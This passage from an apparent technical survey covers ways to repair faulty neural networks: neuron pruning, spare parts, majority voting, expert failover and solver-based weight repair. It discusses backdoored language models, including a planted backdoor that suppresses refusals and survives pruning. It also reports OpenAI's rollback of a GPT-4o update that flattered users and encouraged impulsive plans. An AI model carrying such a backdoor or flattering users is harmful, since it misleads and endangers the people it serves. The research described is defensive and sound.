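Against one of the attacks, the method removed 233 neurons, about 5% of the total. The results depended heavily on which layer the neurons were in. In a small digit classifier, removing two neurons from the second layer cut the attack's success rate to 0.43% and left accuracy at 99.04%, while removing 150 from a later layer left the success rate at 4.42% and accuracy at 92.48%. A more thorough search for harmful changes, with the same ε of 0.4, marked so many neurons as suspicious that one attack still succeeded 31% of the time.

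This is a borderline case of repair without retraining. Gradient descent adjusts the masks but not the weights, so the repaired network is the original with some neurons removed. But the search took 242 seconds, compared with 94 for ordinary fine-tuning, so it saves no computation.

#### Later evaluations

*BackdoorBench* (2024) compared many attacks and defences. It found that Adversarial Neuron Pruning did relatively well whatever share of the training data the attacker had poisoned, except against a few attacks. It also found that how well pruning defences work varies with that share and with the trigger.

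*Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense* (2024) raises a more serious objection. The researchers trained repaired networks for five more epochs on data chosen so that a clean network wouldn't learn the backdoor from it. In networks repaired by Adversarial Neuron Pruning, attack success recovered by about 82% on average. Pruning had apparently broken the connection between trigger and answer but left much of the backdoor in the weights. This matters most to owners who later fine-tune the network or let others do so. If the weights aren't changed, the attack success rate stays low, at least for the triggers tested.

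Results for language models are weaker. *ToxScreen* (2026) tested the idea that a backdoor is concentrated in a few parts of a model while general ability is spread widely. One planted backdoor, which stops a model from refusing requests, worked about 21% of the time. Removing half the attention heads reduced this to about 10%, and removing half the neuron layers reduced it to about 7%. Both removals also lowered scores on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, to between 0.43 and 0.45, roughly three quarters of the original. Since guessing scores 0.25, the models lost around 40% of their advantage over guessing. Deleting half of all weights reduced the backdoor's success to about 2% but left an MMLU score of only 0.30. For a backdoor that changes sentiment, removing heads or layers cut success from 46% to 26%, with a similar loss of general ability.

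The cuts in *ToxScreen* did not target known backdoor parts, and locating those parts better might reduce the damage. In *Backdoor Learning in Language Models and Vision-Language Models* (2026), removing attention heads whose behaviour shifted when the trigger was present raised accuracy on film reviews containing the trigger by up to 22.29%. The researchers removed the heads only to measure what they contributed, and finding them required knowing the trigger. Chapagain, Hamdi and Filali Boubrahimi (2025), in *Pruning Strategies for Backdoor Defense in LLMs*, compared six ways of choosing heads without that knowledge. A gradient-based method worked best when the trigger was a sentence structure, but two others worked better when it was a writing style. A defender who doesn't know the trigger has no obvious way to choose among the methods.

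Both older methods are still standard baselines. *Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions* (2026) applies them to models that combine images and text, and fine-tunes after pruning silent neurons, as Liu and colleagues recommended.

### Whole layers and single weights

The size of a part is a poor guide to how much a network needs it. *Large Language Models Are Overparameterized Text Encoders* (2024) describes language models that lost 30–50% of their layers with little effect on performance. The researchers trained these models further as text encoders, which turn a text into a list of numbers for tasks such as search. The result suggests that text encoders can do without the later layers, but not that an engineer can delete those layers from a chatbot in use. The layer removals in *ToxScreen* involved no such training and did much more damage.

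At the other extreme, a single weight can be indispensable. In *The Super Weight in Large Language Models*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2024) set one of Llama-7B's roughly 7 billion weights to zero. Average accuracy on seven tests fell from 70.11% to 35.14%, and perplexity on Wikipedia text rose from 5.67 to 1,211. They call such a weight a *super weight*. When they instead removed 7,000 other outlier weights, including some larger than the super weight, accuracy was still 69.22% and perplexity was 6.08.

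The super weights they found are mostly in early layers, in the matrix that writes a neuron block's output to the residual stream. The one in Llama-7B multiplies an already large activation to produce an enormous one, which stays the same size through all later layers, whatever the prompt. Without this weight, the model tends to predict very common words. Given "Summer is hot. Winter is", the intact model predicts "cold" with 81.4% probability, while the damaged model's most likely prediction is "the", at 9.0%.

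Because the enormous activation is nearly constant, restoring it is a fair test of replacing a lost part with its usual output. When Yu and colleagues restored the activation without the weight, the model regained about 42% of the lost accuracy, but its perplexity was still 721. The weight evidently also affects other tokens, and a fixed value in one place doesn't restore those effects.

This makes it risky to remove parts by size or at random, but super weights are easy to find. One forward pass is enough to locate them, because a super weight sits where the input and output of its matrix both spike. Yu and colleagues found at most six in any model they examined. An operator can therefore list them in advance, exclude them from pruning and store their values separately.

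Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag (2026), in *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training*, zeroed the listed super weights in five models, which raised perplexity at least several hundredfold in each. In five other models, they zeroed the two largest weights in the same kind of matrix, with no measurable effect. They conclude that the phenomenon isn't universal. Their test doesn't establish this, because a super weight need not be among the largest, and they didn't search those five models for activation spikes. It does confirm that a weight's size is a poor guide to whether it can be safely removed.

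Testing a repaired model with multiple-choice questions can miss severe damage, because a model that can no longer write a sentence may still rank the right answer above three wrong ones. In their experiments, removing two weights from OLMo-7B raised perplexity from 9.59 to 42,024, but accuracy on multiple-choice science questions fell only from 73.3% to 60.5%.

Mixture-of-experts models may be less fragile. In a company blog post, *Language models are getting harder to kill*, Wesel (2025) reports that removing candidate super weights ruined the text generated by one such model, Qwen3-MoE, but not by three others. Wesel suggests that spreading tokens evenly across the experts during training keeps any one weight from becoming essential. The post doesn't test this explanation, and its accuracy figures come from only 570 questions.

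An informal experiment described on an internet forum tried to repair a model after such damage. The experimenter zeroed one of the two super weights of OLMo-1B, and perplexity on a sample of Wikipedia text rose from 17.4 to 2,884. He then froze the model and spent 400 steps training a correction to the matrix row that had contained the weight, so that the outputs would match those of the intact model. Perplexity fell to 25.2, which reversed about 93% of the increase in loss. The correction changed many weights in the row instead of just restoring the deleted one, and keeping only its 16 largest entries worked much less well. The model's other super weight, still intact, is in the same row, which may have made the repair easier. The experiment covered only one deleted weight in one model. It also doesn't count as repair without retraining, because the correction was trained by gradient descent.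 The training needed the intact model, from which the missing weight could have been copied.

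## Switching to spare parts

A spare takes over the whole job of a faulty part, so the network keeps functions it would lose if an engineer only cut the part out. A *hot spare*, such as a second processor that computes the same outputs, runs alongside the original all the time and can take over at once. A *cold spare*, such as a copy of the weights on disk, stays inactive until the original fails, so it uses less power but needs time to start. Some spares fall in between, such as a processor that holds the weights in memory but doesn't compute with them.

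### Standby spares and majority votes

Let r be the probability that a part works when the system needs it. A system with one spare works if the original works, or if the original fails, a detector notices and the spare works. If the detector notices a share d of failures, the reliability is

r + (1 − r) × d × r.

For r = 0.9, a perfect detector gives 0.99, and one that notices 80% of failures gives 0.972.

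*Majority voting* needs no separate detector. Three copies process the same input, and the system uses the answer that at least two of them give. All three copies work with probability r³. Exactly two work with probability 3r²(1 − r), because any one of the three can be the copy that fails. The reliability is therefore

r³ + 3r²(1 − r) = 3r² − 2r³.

For r = 0.9 this is 2.43 − 1.458 = 0.972, so the chance of failure falls from 10% to 2.8%. A single spare with the 80% detector is equally reliable and needs one fewer copy. The two methods are equally reliable when d = 2r − 1. If a part works 99% of the time, the detector has to detect 98% of failures to match the vote, so voting suits reliable parts whose failures are hard to detect. If r is below one half, voting makes the system less reliable, because most of the copies are usually wrong.

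### Shared causes of failure

Both formulas assume that the copies fail independently. Suppose that a shared cause, such as a power cut, stops all three copies 5% of the time. If each copy still works 90% of the time overall, it must avoid failures of its own with probability 0.9/0.95 ≈ 0.947. The vote's reliability is then

0.95 × (3 × 0.947² − 2 × 0.947³) ≈ 0.942.

The chance of failure has more than doubled, from 2.8% to 5.8%. Adding more copies could lower it to 5% but no further. If every failure had a shared cause, three copies would be no more reliable than one.

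Identical copies of a network have the same learned defects, so they all vote for the same wrong answer. They do protect against damage, because a flipped bit or a faulty processor usually affects only one copy. An interface fault affects every copy that uses the same converter or input-preparation software.

Engineers guard against design defects by using spares of different designs. The equivalent for neural networks is a set of separately trained models, but these make many of the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 language models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked among the three wrong options at random. In a second collection, of 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%.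 Models from the same company agreed more often. So did more accurate models, even after the researchers controlled for company and architecture. The models that would individually make the best spares are therefore especially likely to make the same mistake when they are wrong.

Two models may agree on wrong answers more often than random choice would predict because all models are more likely to give some wrong answers than others. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, corrected for this across 38 models and ten benchmarks by using the other models' answers to estimate how often two models would pick the same wrong answer by coincidence. They scored agreement beyond that rate on a scale where 0 means no excess and 1 is the maximum. They also measured how differently two models write by how much space is saved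 when their texts are compressed together. Excess agreement averaged 0.167 for the pairs that wrote most alike and 0.086 for the pairs that differed most. Differences in what the texts meant hardly mattered, with corresponding averages of 0.141 and 0.139. An engineer who chooses spares that write very differently, rather than alike, might halve the excess agreement.

*Odds Law* expresses the effect as a number of independent voters. *Odds Law* (2026) shows that if the correlation between votes is γ, the votes of n models are only as steady as those of

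n / (1 + (n − 1)γ)

independent models. With γ = 0.1, a thousand models are worth about ten. A large majority can still be almost always right, provided that the shared causes never make the typical model more likely to be wrong than right. Where they do, extra voters only make the wrong answer more certain. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion from the votes of 28 language models, and finds that shared errors can also change how many votes a committee should require before it accepts an answer.

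*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that a majority vote of 15 models answered fewer questions correctly (84.3%) than the best single model (90.5%). For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model was right, but voting didn't always select the right answer. On average, 87% of the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option.

Voting can still be worthwhile when failures are correlated. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) tested it on ordinary programs written by AI systems. The study ran 48 programs, all written to the same specification for deciding whether to authorise a missile launch, on a million inputs each. Two or more programs failed together on 429 inputs, compared with 115 expected if failures were independent. A single program failed 387 times on average, and a group of three with voting failed 131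 times on average. If failures had been independent, groups would have averaged less than one failure.

Of the 17,296 possible groups of three, 11,844 never failed, and the other 5,452 averaged about 416 failures each, slightly more than the average single program. Many of the shared failures came from hard or ambiguous parts of the specification. Another test of AI-written programs, *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026), found that voting achieved less than half the gain expected if programs failed independently. No combination of models beat the best single model, and the strongest pair had a reliability of 0.97, compared with 0.98 for its better member. An operator should therefore compare the vote with the best single model, not the average one, before paying for several models.

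### Duplicated neurons

Sparing is also possible inside a network. In the exclusive-or network, we can replace h3 by two copies, h3a and h3b, each with an output weight of −1:

y = h1 + h2 − h3a − h3b.

The answers don't change, so this needs no training. If h3b fails, the answer for (1,1) becomes 1 + 1 − 1 = 1, which is still wrong but closer to 0 than the 2 we get when the only h3 fails. Doubling the weight of h3a to −2 restores the correct answer. Someone has to detect the failure first, though, because doubling the weight while both copies work would give 1 + 1 − 2 − 1 = −1.

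With enough copies of each neuron, faults don't need to be detected. Suppose the user rounds the output to the nearest whole number, so that any error below 0.5 is harmless. Five copies of h3 with an output weight of −0.4 each, and three copies each of h1 and h2 with weights of 1/3, compute the same function as the original network. Losing any one of these 11 neurons changes the output by at most 0.4, which rounding corrects. But protecting this small network against a single dead neuron takes almost four times as many neurons.

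El Mhamdi and Guerraoui (2017), in *When Neurons Fail*, derived a general rule for networks with a single layer of neurons whose activations lie between 0 and 1. If a neuron dies, the output changes by at most the neuron's output weight. If the largest such weight is w, then N dead neurons change the output by at most N × w. A network whose error is at most ε′ when intact will therefore stay within a permitted error of ε if

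N ≤ (ε − ε′) / w.

The rule assumes the worst case, in which the neurons with the largest weights die and the input fully activates them. No better guarantee is possible for this case. A network with only the minimum number of neurons needed to achieve the permitted error can't tolerate losing any. Networks usually have more neurons than that, so some can fail.

In deeper networks, later layers can amplify the error, so the limit also depends on those layers' weights and sizes, the steepness of the activation function, and the depth at which the neuron failed. A neuron that sends arbitrary values is much worse than one that goes silent. El Mhamdi and Guerraoui prove that if those values are unbounded, no network can tolerate even one such neuron.

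Random failures usually do less harm than the worst case. El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and Rouault (2017), in *On The Robustness of a Neural Network*, proved a limit on the expected error when some neurons die, though they admit it can look too pessimistic for the average case. El-Mhamdi, Guerraoui and colleagues (2019), in *The Probabilistic Fault Tolerance of Neural Networks in the Continuous Limit*, derived another limit for small random losses in layers where neighbouring neurons behave similarly. These limits are useful because nobody can test every combination of failures. A layer of 1,000 neurons has about 166 million possible sets of three. Neither limit helps against a learned defect, because each copy of a defective neuron has the same defect.

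### Spare rows and columns on a chip

Chip designers can put the spares in the hardware instead, for example by adding a few extra columns to a grid of multipliers. If a test after manufacture finds a broken multiplier, the control circuits shift the work of its column, and of every column after it, one place towards the spare. The weights keep their values, so the network gives exactly the same answers as before. Pruning around defective multipliers needs no spare columns but sets some weights to zero.

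Replacing whole columns is wasteful when defects are scattered. In a grid of 256 × 256 multipliers, four random defects will usually lie in four different columns, and replacing those columns takes 1.6% more hardware. If 0.1% of the multipliers (about 66) are defective, a column has no defect with probability 0.999²⁵⁶ ≈ 0.77, so about 58 columns need replacing, and some of the spares will be defective too. Spare columns are therefore practical for a handful of defects. When a quarter of the multipliers are faulty, virtually every column contains a defect, and pruning is the better choice.

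### Experts lost with a failed device

The experts in a mixture-of-experts model are the most natural parts of a large network to replace with spares, because the router already sends each token to only some of them. Operators spread the experts over many processors. Each layer has to wait for all the experts it called, so one failed processor can stop the whole service. Operators usually respond by restarting everything.

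*ReviveMoE* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a faster recovery system at Huawei, with three ways of dealing with lost experts. If other processors hold copies, the system updates its list of expert locations. Operators often keep copies of busy experts to share the load, but a rarely used expert may have no copy. The system can also load the lost weights from disk onto another processor, which takes over the failed one's job. Or it can *mask* the lost experts by setting their router scores to minus infinity, so that the router picks the next-best ones.

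In a test of ReviveMoE with DeepSeek V3, a model with 671 billion weights, on 80 processors, a restart took 83.1 seconds. Recovery took 10.2 seconds with copies or masking, but about 53 seconds when the system had to load weights from disk.

Masking changes the model, so the researchers also measured how much its quality dropped. In one test they masked the experts that the model used most for each task, and in the other they masked experts at regular intervals.

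| Share of experts masked | Average of ten scores, most-used masked | Average of ten scores, regular intervals | Maths problems, most-used masked | Maths problems, regular intervals |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.683 | 0.683 | 0.641 | 0.641 |
| 1/32 | 0.681 | 0.679 | 0.650 | 0.635 |
| 1/8 | 0.663 | 0.668 | 0.540 | 0.589 |
| 1/4 | 0.625 | 0.641 | 0.318 | 0.534 |
| 1/2 | 0.542 | 0.631 | 0.111 | 0.523 |

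If 32 processors share the experts equally, one failure removes 1/32 of them, and a loss of that size made almost no difference. With larger losses, the average score is misleadingly high because nine of the ten scores come from multiple-choice tests, which can miss serious damage. Performance fell by far the most on the maths problems, the only task in which the model had to write out an answer.

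In *Surviving Partial Rank Failures in Wide Expert-Parallel MoE Inference*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2026) reject masking because a model with missing experts is no longer the model the operator meant to run. Judging by the scores for a loss of 1/32, the difference seems small on common tasks, but those experts could still matter for rarer ones. Sun and colleagues' system, EEP, resumes service only when every expert is available again. It first looks for copies of the missing experts on the surviving GPUs. If an expert has no copy there, EEP fetches it from a backup in ordinary computer memory, which is much faster than a disk. For DeepSeek V3, this backup took up 167.5 GB on each of four machines.

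After losing one GPU, EEP paused for 11 seconds and then continued at reduced speed. It paused again for 8 seconds when the repaired GPU rejoined (one of the paper's plots gives 4 seconds). A full restart took 348 seconds. EEP's advantage over a full restart can't be compared directly with ReviveMoE's, because the two teams used different hardware and counted different steps as part of a restart.

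Interruptions are shortest when the spare parts are already loaded. Zhang, Tam and colleagues (2026), in *Making MoE-based LLM Inference Resilient with Tarragon*, keep "shadow experts" idle in unused GPU memory until a failure. An expert stores no information about earlier tokens, so the system can send the same input to the shadow expert and continue. This cut the interruption from about 64 seconds to 0.3 seconds. Attention layers are harder to replace because they store information about each conversation. The system continuously saves this information elsewhere, and it recovered from the loss of an attention processor in 0.4 seconds. When nothing failed, its speed was within 2.8% of a comparable system without these protections. The test model, Mixtral-8×7B, has only eight experts per layer and left plenty of memory free on 16 large GPUs. A model that fills its GPUs has less room for shadow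 experts.

All three systems respond to processors that stop working or report a fault. Sun and colleagues explicitly exclude silent data corruption. A GPU that miscalculates but still responds on time would stay in service, so an operator would need the checksums or range checks described earlier to trigger the switch.

### A patch beside a faulty stage

Most networks have no router and no copies of their layers. *PatchNAS* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2023) adds a small network that corrects an image classifier when it is likely to fail. The method divides the classifier into stages of several layers each and leaves the classifier's weights unchanged.

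To find the faulty stage, the method gives each stage a *probe*, a small classifier that tries to recognise the image from that stage's output. For an image that the network gets wrong, it computes each stage's *Fisher information*, the average squared gradient of the log-probability of the correct answer with respect to the stage's weights. It treats the stage with the highest value as faulty. This is the stage whose weights most influence the answer, which may not be the stage where the failure began.

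These gradients require the correct answer, which isn't available in use. Fang and colleagues therefore train a *patch gate* to predict the Fisher information from the outputs of the stages. If the predicted values add up to more than a threshold, the gate activates the patch at the stage with the highest prediction. The patch receives the same input as the stage, and its output is added to the stage's:

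corrected output = stage(input) + patch(input).

The original stage keeps running, so the patch is a correction rather than a true spare. One patch serves all the stages. A search program chooses the patch's structure using unlabelled images, and gradient descent then trains its weights on labelled failures. This is still training, but like LoRA, it trains only an added module.

PatchNAS was tested on images that the original classifier had got wrong, with 15 kinds of disturbance such as blur, fog and snow. With one kind of disturbance at a time, the patched networks got 23–37% of the images right on average, compared with 21–32% for the best competing method, which retrained the whole network. On a mixture of all 15, one patched classifier got 30.3% right, and three of its four competitors did better. The added modules were 8–23% of the size of the original network. Most repairs took about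 ten minutes or less, while some competing methods took many hours.

Most failures therefore remained even with the patch. The gate was fairly good at recognising likely failures. In most tests, it scored a failing image higher than a normal one more than 90% of the time. But it also reacted to roughly 3–6% of the ordinary training images, where the patch could change a correct answer.

### Rolling back a whole model

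The entire model is often the easiest part of an AI service to replace, because an older version accepts the same inputs and returns the same kind of output. Unlike an identical copy, an older version can protect against a learned defect if a later update introduced it.

On Friday 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The new version was *sycophantic*, meaning that it flattered users and encouraged their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. OpenAI described what happened in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). By Sunday the company had concluded that this behaviour was unacceptable, and that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives before a conversation, to reduce the problem. On Monday it began to switch back to the previous version, which took about 24 hours because the company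 wanted to keep the service stable.

Detecting the fault took longer than making the switch. Before the release, the results had looked good in OpenAI's automated tests and in a trial with a small group of users. Some expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company had no test specifically for sycophancy and released the model.

The update combined several changes, including new uses of user feedback and more recent data. In its early assessment, OpenAI said that each had seemed beneficial alone but that together they may have caused the sycophancy. The rollback removed all of them, including any that had improved the model.

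## Changing weights to meet a written specification

OpenAI could undo its update because it still had a version of the model that behaved better. When no earlier version or spare behaves correctly, someone has to write down what the network should do and then find weights that make it do that. The specification may list individual inputs with their correct answers or cover a range of inputs, such as every situation in which another aircraft is near and approaching from the left.

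### The smallest change that works

Many sets of weights meet a given specification, including some that ruin everything else the network does. Repairers therefore usually look for the smallest sufficient change:

minimise ‖δ‖ subject to f(x; θ + δ) ∈ S(x) for every stated input x.

Here θ stands for the current weights, δ for the change, and S(x) for the set of acceptable outputs for x. The size ‖δ‖ can be, for example, the largest change to any one weight or the square root of the sum of the squared changes.

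The problem is easiest if only the last layer may change. The last layer's inputs are then fixed for each example in the specification, and one forward pass computes them. Each output is a weighted sum of these inputs plus a constant, with the weights as unknowns. Requiring an output of 1 therefore gives a linear equation in the weights, and requiring a higher score for "cat" than for "dog" gives a linear inequality. Linear programming can solve large systems of such equations and inequalities quickly.

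In the exclusive-or network with h3 dead, let a and b be the output weights of h1 and h2, and c a constant. The four correct answers require

c = 0, a + c = 1, b + c = 1, a + b + c = 0.

The first three equations give a = b = 1, which turns the fourth into 2 = 0. Allowing a small error doesn't help. For any weights, the outputs for (0,0) and (1,1) have the same sum as the outputs for (1,0) and (0,1), but the correct outputs sum to 0 and 2 respectively. At least one output must therefore be wrong by 0.5 or more, and the largest error is smallest when the network outputs 0.5 for every input.

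A solution does exist if the specification covers only the failing input, (1,1). The only condition is then a + b + c = 0, and the smallest change that meets it (in the sum of squares) lowers each of the three numbers by 2/3. The answer for (1,1) becomes 0, as specified, but the other three answers become −2/3, −1/3 and −1/3.

Goldberger and colleagues used a solver to find the smallest last-layer changes that would stop a handwritten-digit classifier with 150 hidden neurons from giving specified answers for certain images. Fu and Li tested the repaired networks and found that every repair worked on those images. However, accuracy on ordinary test images fell from 96.8% to 87.5% after a repair for one image, to 57.1% after a repair for five, and to 6.7% after a repair for 25.

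Changing the hidden neurons can repair the exclusive-or network. If h1 becomes ReLU(x1 + x2), h2 becomes ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1), and their output weights are 1 and −2, all four answers are correct. But such a repair is harder to compute. Whether a neuron is on or off for a given input depends on the weights the solver is trying to find, so the solver needs a yes/no variable for every combination of neuron and input. If two layers change at once, as they do here, the unknown weights also multiply each other.

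*Local Repair of Neural Networks Using Optimization* (Majd, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) avoids these products by changing one layer at a time. One test network had two hidden layers of three neurons and rotated points by 45 degrees. The repair used 200 sample points and had to keep the network's outputs inside a diamond-shaped area. Repairing the first layer therefore takes 2 × 3 × 200 = 1,200 yes/no variables, while repairing the last layer takes none. Repairs to earlier layers needed more computation but were worthwhile because they kept the outputs closer to the original targets. To limit side effects, Majd and colleagues also include the original training loss in the quantity they minimise.

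### Searching for new weights

Another way to repair a network is to search for good weights by trial and error. In *Search Based Repair of Deep Neural Networks*, Sohn, Kang and Yoo (2019) describe Arachne, a tool that changes a few weights in the last layer of an image classifier. Arachne first computes how strongly the loss on the failing images depends on each weight and keeps the top 20 weights per failing image. It then computes the *forward impact* of each of these, which is the weight multiplied by the activation it receives. A weight can score high on one measure and low on the other, so Arachne discards a weight only if another scores higher on both, which usually leaves about five weights.

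Arachne then looks for better values with a *particle swarm*. Each of 100 particles is one set of values for the chosen weights. In every round, a particle continues partly in its old direction and also moves towards the best values it has found so far and the best that any particle has found, with some randomness. Arachne scores each set of values by

(failures corrected + 1) / (loss on failing images + 1) + (correct answers kept + 1) / (loss on correct images + 1),

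using 200 images that the network originally got right. It uses gradients only to choose the weights, and forward passes to judge the new values.

The researchers tested Arachne on image classifiers for clothing, traffic signs and CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. They had stopped training early so that the classifiers would make many mistakes. Arachne corrected a single misclassified image in 20% of runs for clothing, 63% for traffic signs and 37% for CIFAR-10. When it changed randomly chosen weights instead, it never corrected the image, which agrees with the control experiments on Shapley-guided repair.

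The most common mistake on CIFAR-10 was classifying cats as dogs. Given five such images, Arachne corrected about half of them on average and caused almost no new errors on the 200 images it was checking. The mistake also became 21.3% less common on new images. But across the 10,000 test images, an average repair corrected 106 and caused 98 new errors, about half of them on images of dogs. Arachne had mostly moved the boundary between cats and dogs. Retraining on the same few images corrected 549 test images and caused 452 new errors, spread over many more classes.

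The damage also accumulates with successive repairs. Sohn and colleagues gave Arachne 20 misclassified images one after another, this time with a fully trained CIFAR-10 classifier, and it corrected 15 of them. Accuracy on 5,000 other images fell from 72.3% to 70.0%, a net loss of about 115 correct answers. The researchers recommend such patches only as a stopgap until the network can be retrained.

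#### Using the training history

Tokui, Tokumoto and colleagues (2022) tried to reduce this damage with a tool called *NeuRecover*. It compares the finished network with the version saved one round of training earlier. It selects weights that changed a lot in that round and strongly affect images the network began to get wrong, but leaves out weights that strongly affect images it began to get right. It then runs a particle swarm like Arachne's, with a scoring formula that uses proportions of images instead of counts. This change to the formula prevented more damage than any other change to Arachne's design that the researchers tested.

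One test used a larger CIFAR-10 classifier with an accuracy of 80.9%. Arachne's code was not public, so Tokui and colleagues wrote their own version for the comparison.

| Method | Wrong answers corrected | Right answers broken | Accuracy afterwards |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| NeuRecover | 16.7% | 4.1% | 80.8% |
| Arachne | 10.9% | 3.8% | 79.9% |
| Retraining with the failing images added | 36.2% | 5.1% | 83.7% |

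The percentages in the first two columns are not directly comparable, because the network gave far more right answers than wrong ones before the repair. NeuRecover corrected its answers on about 320 images and made its answers wrong on about 330 others.

It did less damage when the target was a single type of mistake. In the cat-and-dog case, it broke only 0.5% of the right answers, compared with 3.7% for Arachne and 4.9% for retraining. But it also corrected only 4.6% of the misclassified cats, while Arachne corrected 33.2%.

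### Solving for weights in a hidden layer

Usman, Gopinath and colleagues (2021) combine localisation with a constraint solver in *NNrepair*, a tool that can repair the last layer or a hidden one. A specification usually gives only the correct final output, so to repair a hidden layer, the tool must first infer what its neurons should do. It runs many inputs through the network and looks for patterns of neuron activity among those the network classifies correctly. For example, neuron 12 may be on and neuron 30 off for nearly all correctly classified images of a seven. If neuron 30 is on for a seven that the network misclassifies, the tool marks that neuron as potentially faulty.

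In a small example from the study, a suspicious neuron receives 2.5 and 2.75 from the two neurons before it, with weights of 2 and −1.5. Its sum is 2 × 2.5 − 1.5 × 2.75 = 0.875, so it is on, but the pattern requires it to be off. The tool chooses the incoming weight that contributes more on failing inputs than on correct ones, here the −1.5, and adds an unknown δ:

2 × 2.5 + (−1.5 + δ) × 2.75 ≤ 0.

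This holds if δ is at most about −0.32. The correctly classified inputs add similar conditions. The solver returned δ = −0.4, which switches the neuron off for the failing input and leaves the other classifications unchanged.

NNrepair computes a separate repair for each class because solving for all classes at once is too hard. Even a single class may have no solution. For the last layer, NNrepair changed only five weights per class and used about five failing and five correct inputs, since larger numbers often led to contradictory constraints, as in the exclusive-or network. It then combines the repaired networks, for example by merging their changes into one network or by running them all and choosing the most confident answer.

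The researchers tested the method on two digit classifiers and on a CIFAR-10 classifier with 890,000 weights. Overall accuracy rose by at most 0.2 percentage points. The best result was on a digit classifier with a backdoor. Its accuracy on images with the trigger rose from 10.4% to 55.9%, but its accuracy on ordinary images fell by 3.1 points. A similar repair of a CIFAR-10 classifier gained only 3.8 points.

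These results are probably too optimistic because, for each network, they come from the best of several ways of combining the repairs, selected on the test data. The choice made a large difference for the digit classifier with the backdoor, where choosing the most confident answer gave 55.9% accuracy but voting left it at 10.4%, the same as without repair. Running all the repaired versions of a hidden layer also made a network almost eight times slower, though merging them avoided this.

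### Provable repair

The solver in NNrepair guarantees its constraints only for the inputs it was given. A specification for a range of inputs applies to infinitely many of them, so they can't all be listed. In 2021, Sotoudeh and Thakur developed provable repair, a method that can handle such a range and also avoids the yes/no variables.

One repair method runs two copies of the network. The first keeps the original weights and only determines which neurons are on. The second computes the output with the repaired weights but takes its on/off settings from the first. Changing a weight in the second copy therefore can't switch a neuron on or off, so if only one layer is changed, the output depends linearly on that layer's weights. Linear programming can then find the smallest change to that layer that meets the specification, if one exists.

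We can apply this method to the exclusive-or network with h3 dead. Let the second copy compute x1 + q·x2 when the original h1 is on, and s·x1 + x2 when the original h2 is on. The answers for (0,0), (1,0) and (0,1) are correct for any q and s, so repairing the hidden layer only requires solving one linear equation for (1,1), which is (1 + q) + (s + 1) = 0. Setting both q and s to −1 solves it.

However, the repaired network's output can jump between the stated inputs. The network outputs 1 for (1, 0) but 0 for (1, 0.01), because the original h2 switches on as soon as x2 rises above 0, and the output becomes (x1 − x2) + (x2 − x1) = 0. An ordinary ReLU network can't make such a jump, because its output changes continuously with its input. Fu and Li count these jumps among the method's weaknesses.

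To cover a range of inputs, provable repair uses the fact that a ReLU network divides its inputs into *linear regions*. Within a region no neuron switches on or off, so the output is a linear function of the input plus a constant. Every output in the region is therefore a weighted average of the outputs at its corners, and checking the corners is enough if every weighted average of two acceptable outputs is also acceptable. But the number of corners can grow exponentially with the number of input dimensions. An ordinary cube has 8, and its equivalent with one dimension for each pixel of a 28 × 28 image has 2⁷⁸⁴. According to Fu and Li, the original tool could compute linear regions only in two dimensions.

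A later version, APRNN, preserves the network's architecture, so there is no second copy. In general, constraints that hold each neuron on a chosen side of zero for every stated input can keep the problem linear without a second copy. They also rule out any repair that requires a neuron to cross to the other side.

### Patching one linear region

Fu and Li's tool, REASSURE, adds a patch network for each faulty region, of the kind described in the first section. Each neuron contributes one of the linear inequalities that define the region. Linear programming finds a correction p(x) = cx + d that makes the output acceptable everywhere in the region while keeping the largest correction as small as possible. Reformulating the problem avoids having to list the region's corners.

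The correction must not apply elsewhere, so REASSURE also builds a function that equals 1 inside the region and falls to 0 just outside it. For a boundary z ≥ 0, it uses

g(z) = ReLU(γz + 1) − ReLU(γz),

which is 1 when z is at least 0, and 0 when z is −1/γ or less. Suppose the region is the interval from 0 to 1, the patch subtracts 0.5 there, and γ is 100. At 1.005 the patch subtracts only 0.25, and from 1.01 onwards it does nothing.

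Fu and Li prove that, if γ is large enough, the patch doesn't affect any region that doesn't touch the repaired one. It also doesn't make a neighbouring region violate the specification if that region met it before.

The proof doesn't cover inputs in the repaired region that the specification leaves out. In the exclusive-or network with h3 dead, all four inputs lie in one linear region, where the network computes x1 + x2. After a patch adds cx + d, the outputs for (0,0) and (1,1) still have the same sum as those for (0,1) and (1,0), so a patch that corrects (1,1) must make at least one other answer wrong. Large networks have far more regions, so this problem is much less likely to matter for them.

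Fu and Li compared REASSURE with provable repair on three networks. Both methods corrected everything in the specification. The table shows overall accuracy for the largest repair of each network.

| Network | Repaired | Before | Provable repair | REASSURE |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Digit classifier, two layers of 256 neurons | 100 images | 98.0% | 96.1% | 99.0% |
| AlexNet variant, about 60 million weights | 50 images | 83.1% | 68.9% | 81.3% |
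| Collision avoidance, five layers of 25 neurons | 87 regions | 97.9% | 85.6% | 97.8% |

The inventors of one of the two methods made the comparison, but the differences are large for the two larger repairs. For AlexNet, REASSURE placed its patch near the end of the network because the original images have too many dimensions. The guarantee therefore applies to the network's internal features, and a patch can affect images that look quite different from the one it was meant to correct.

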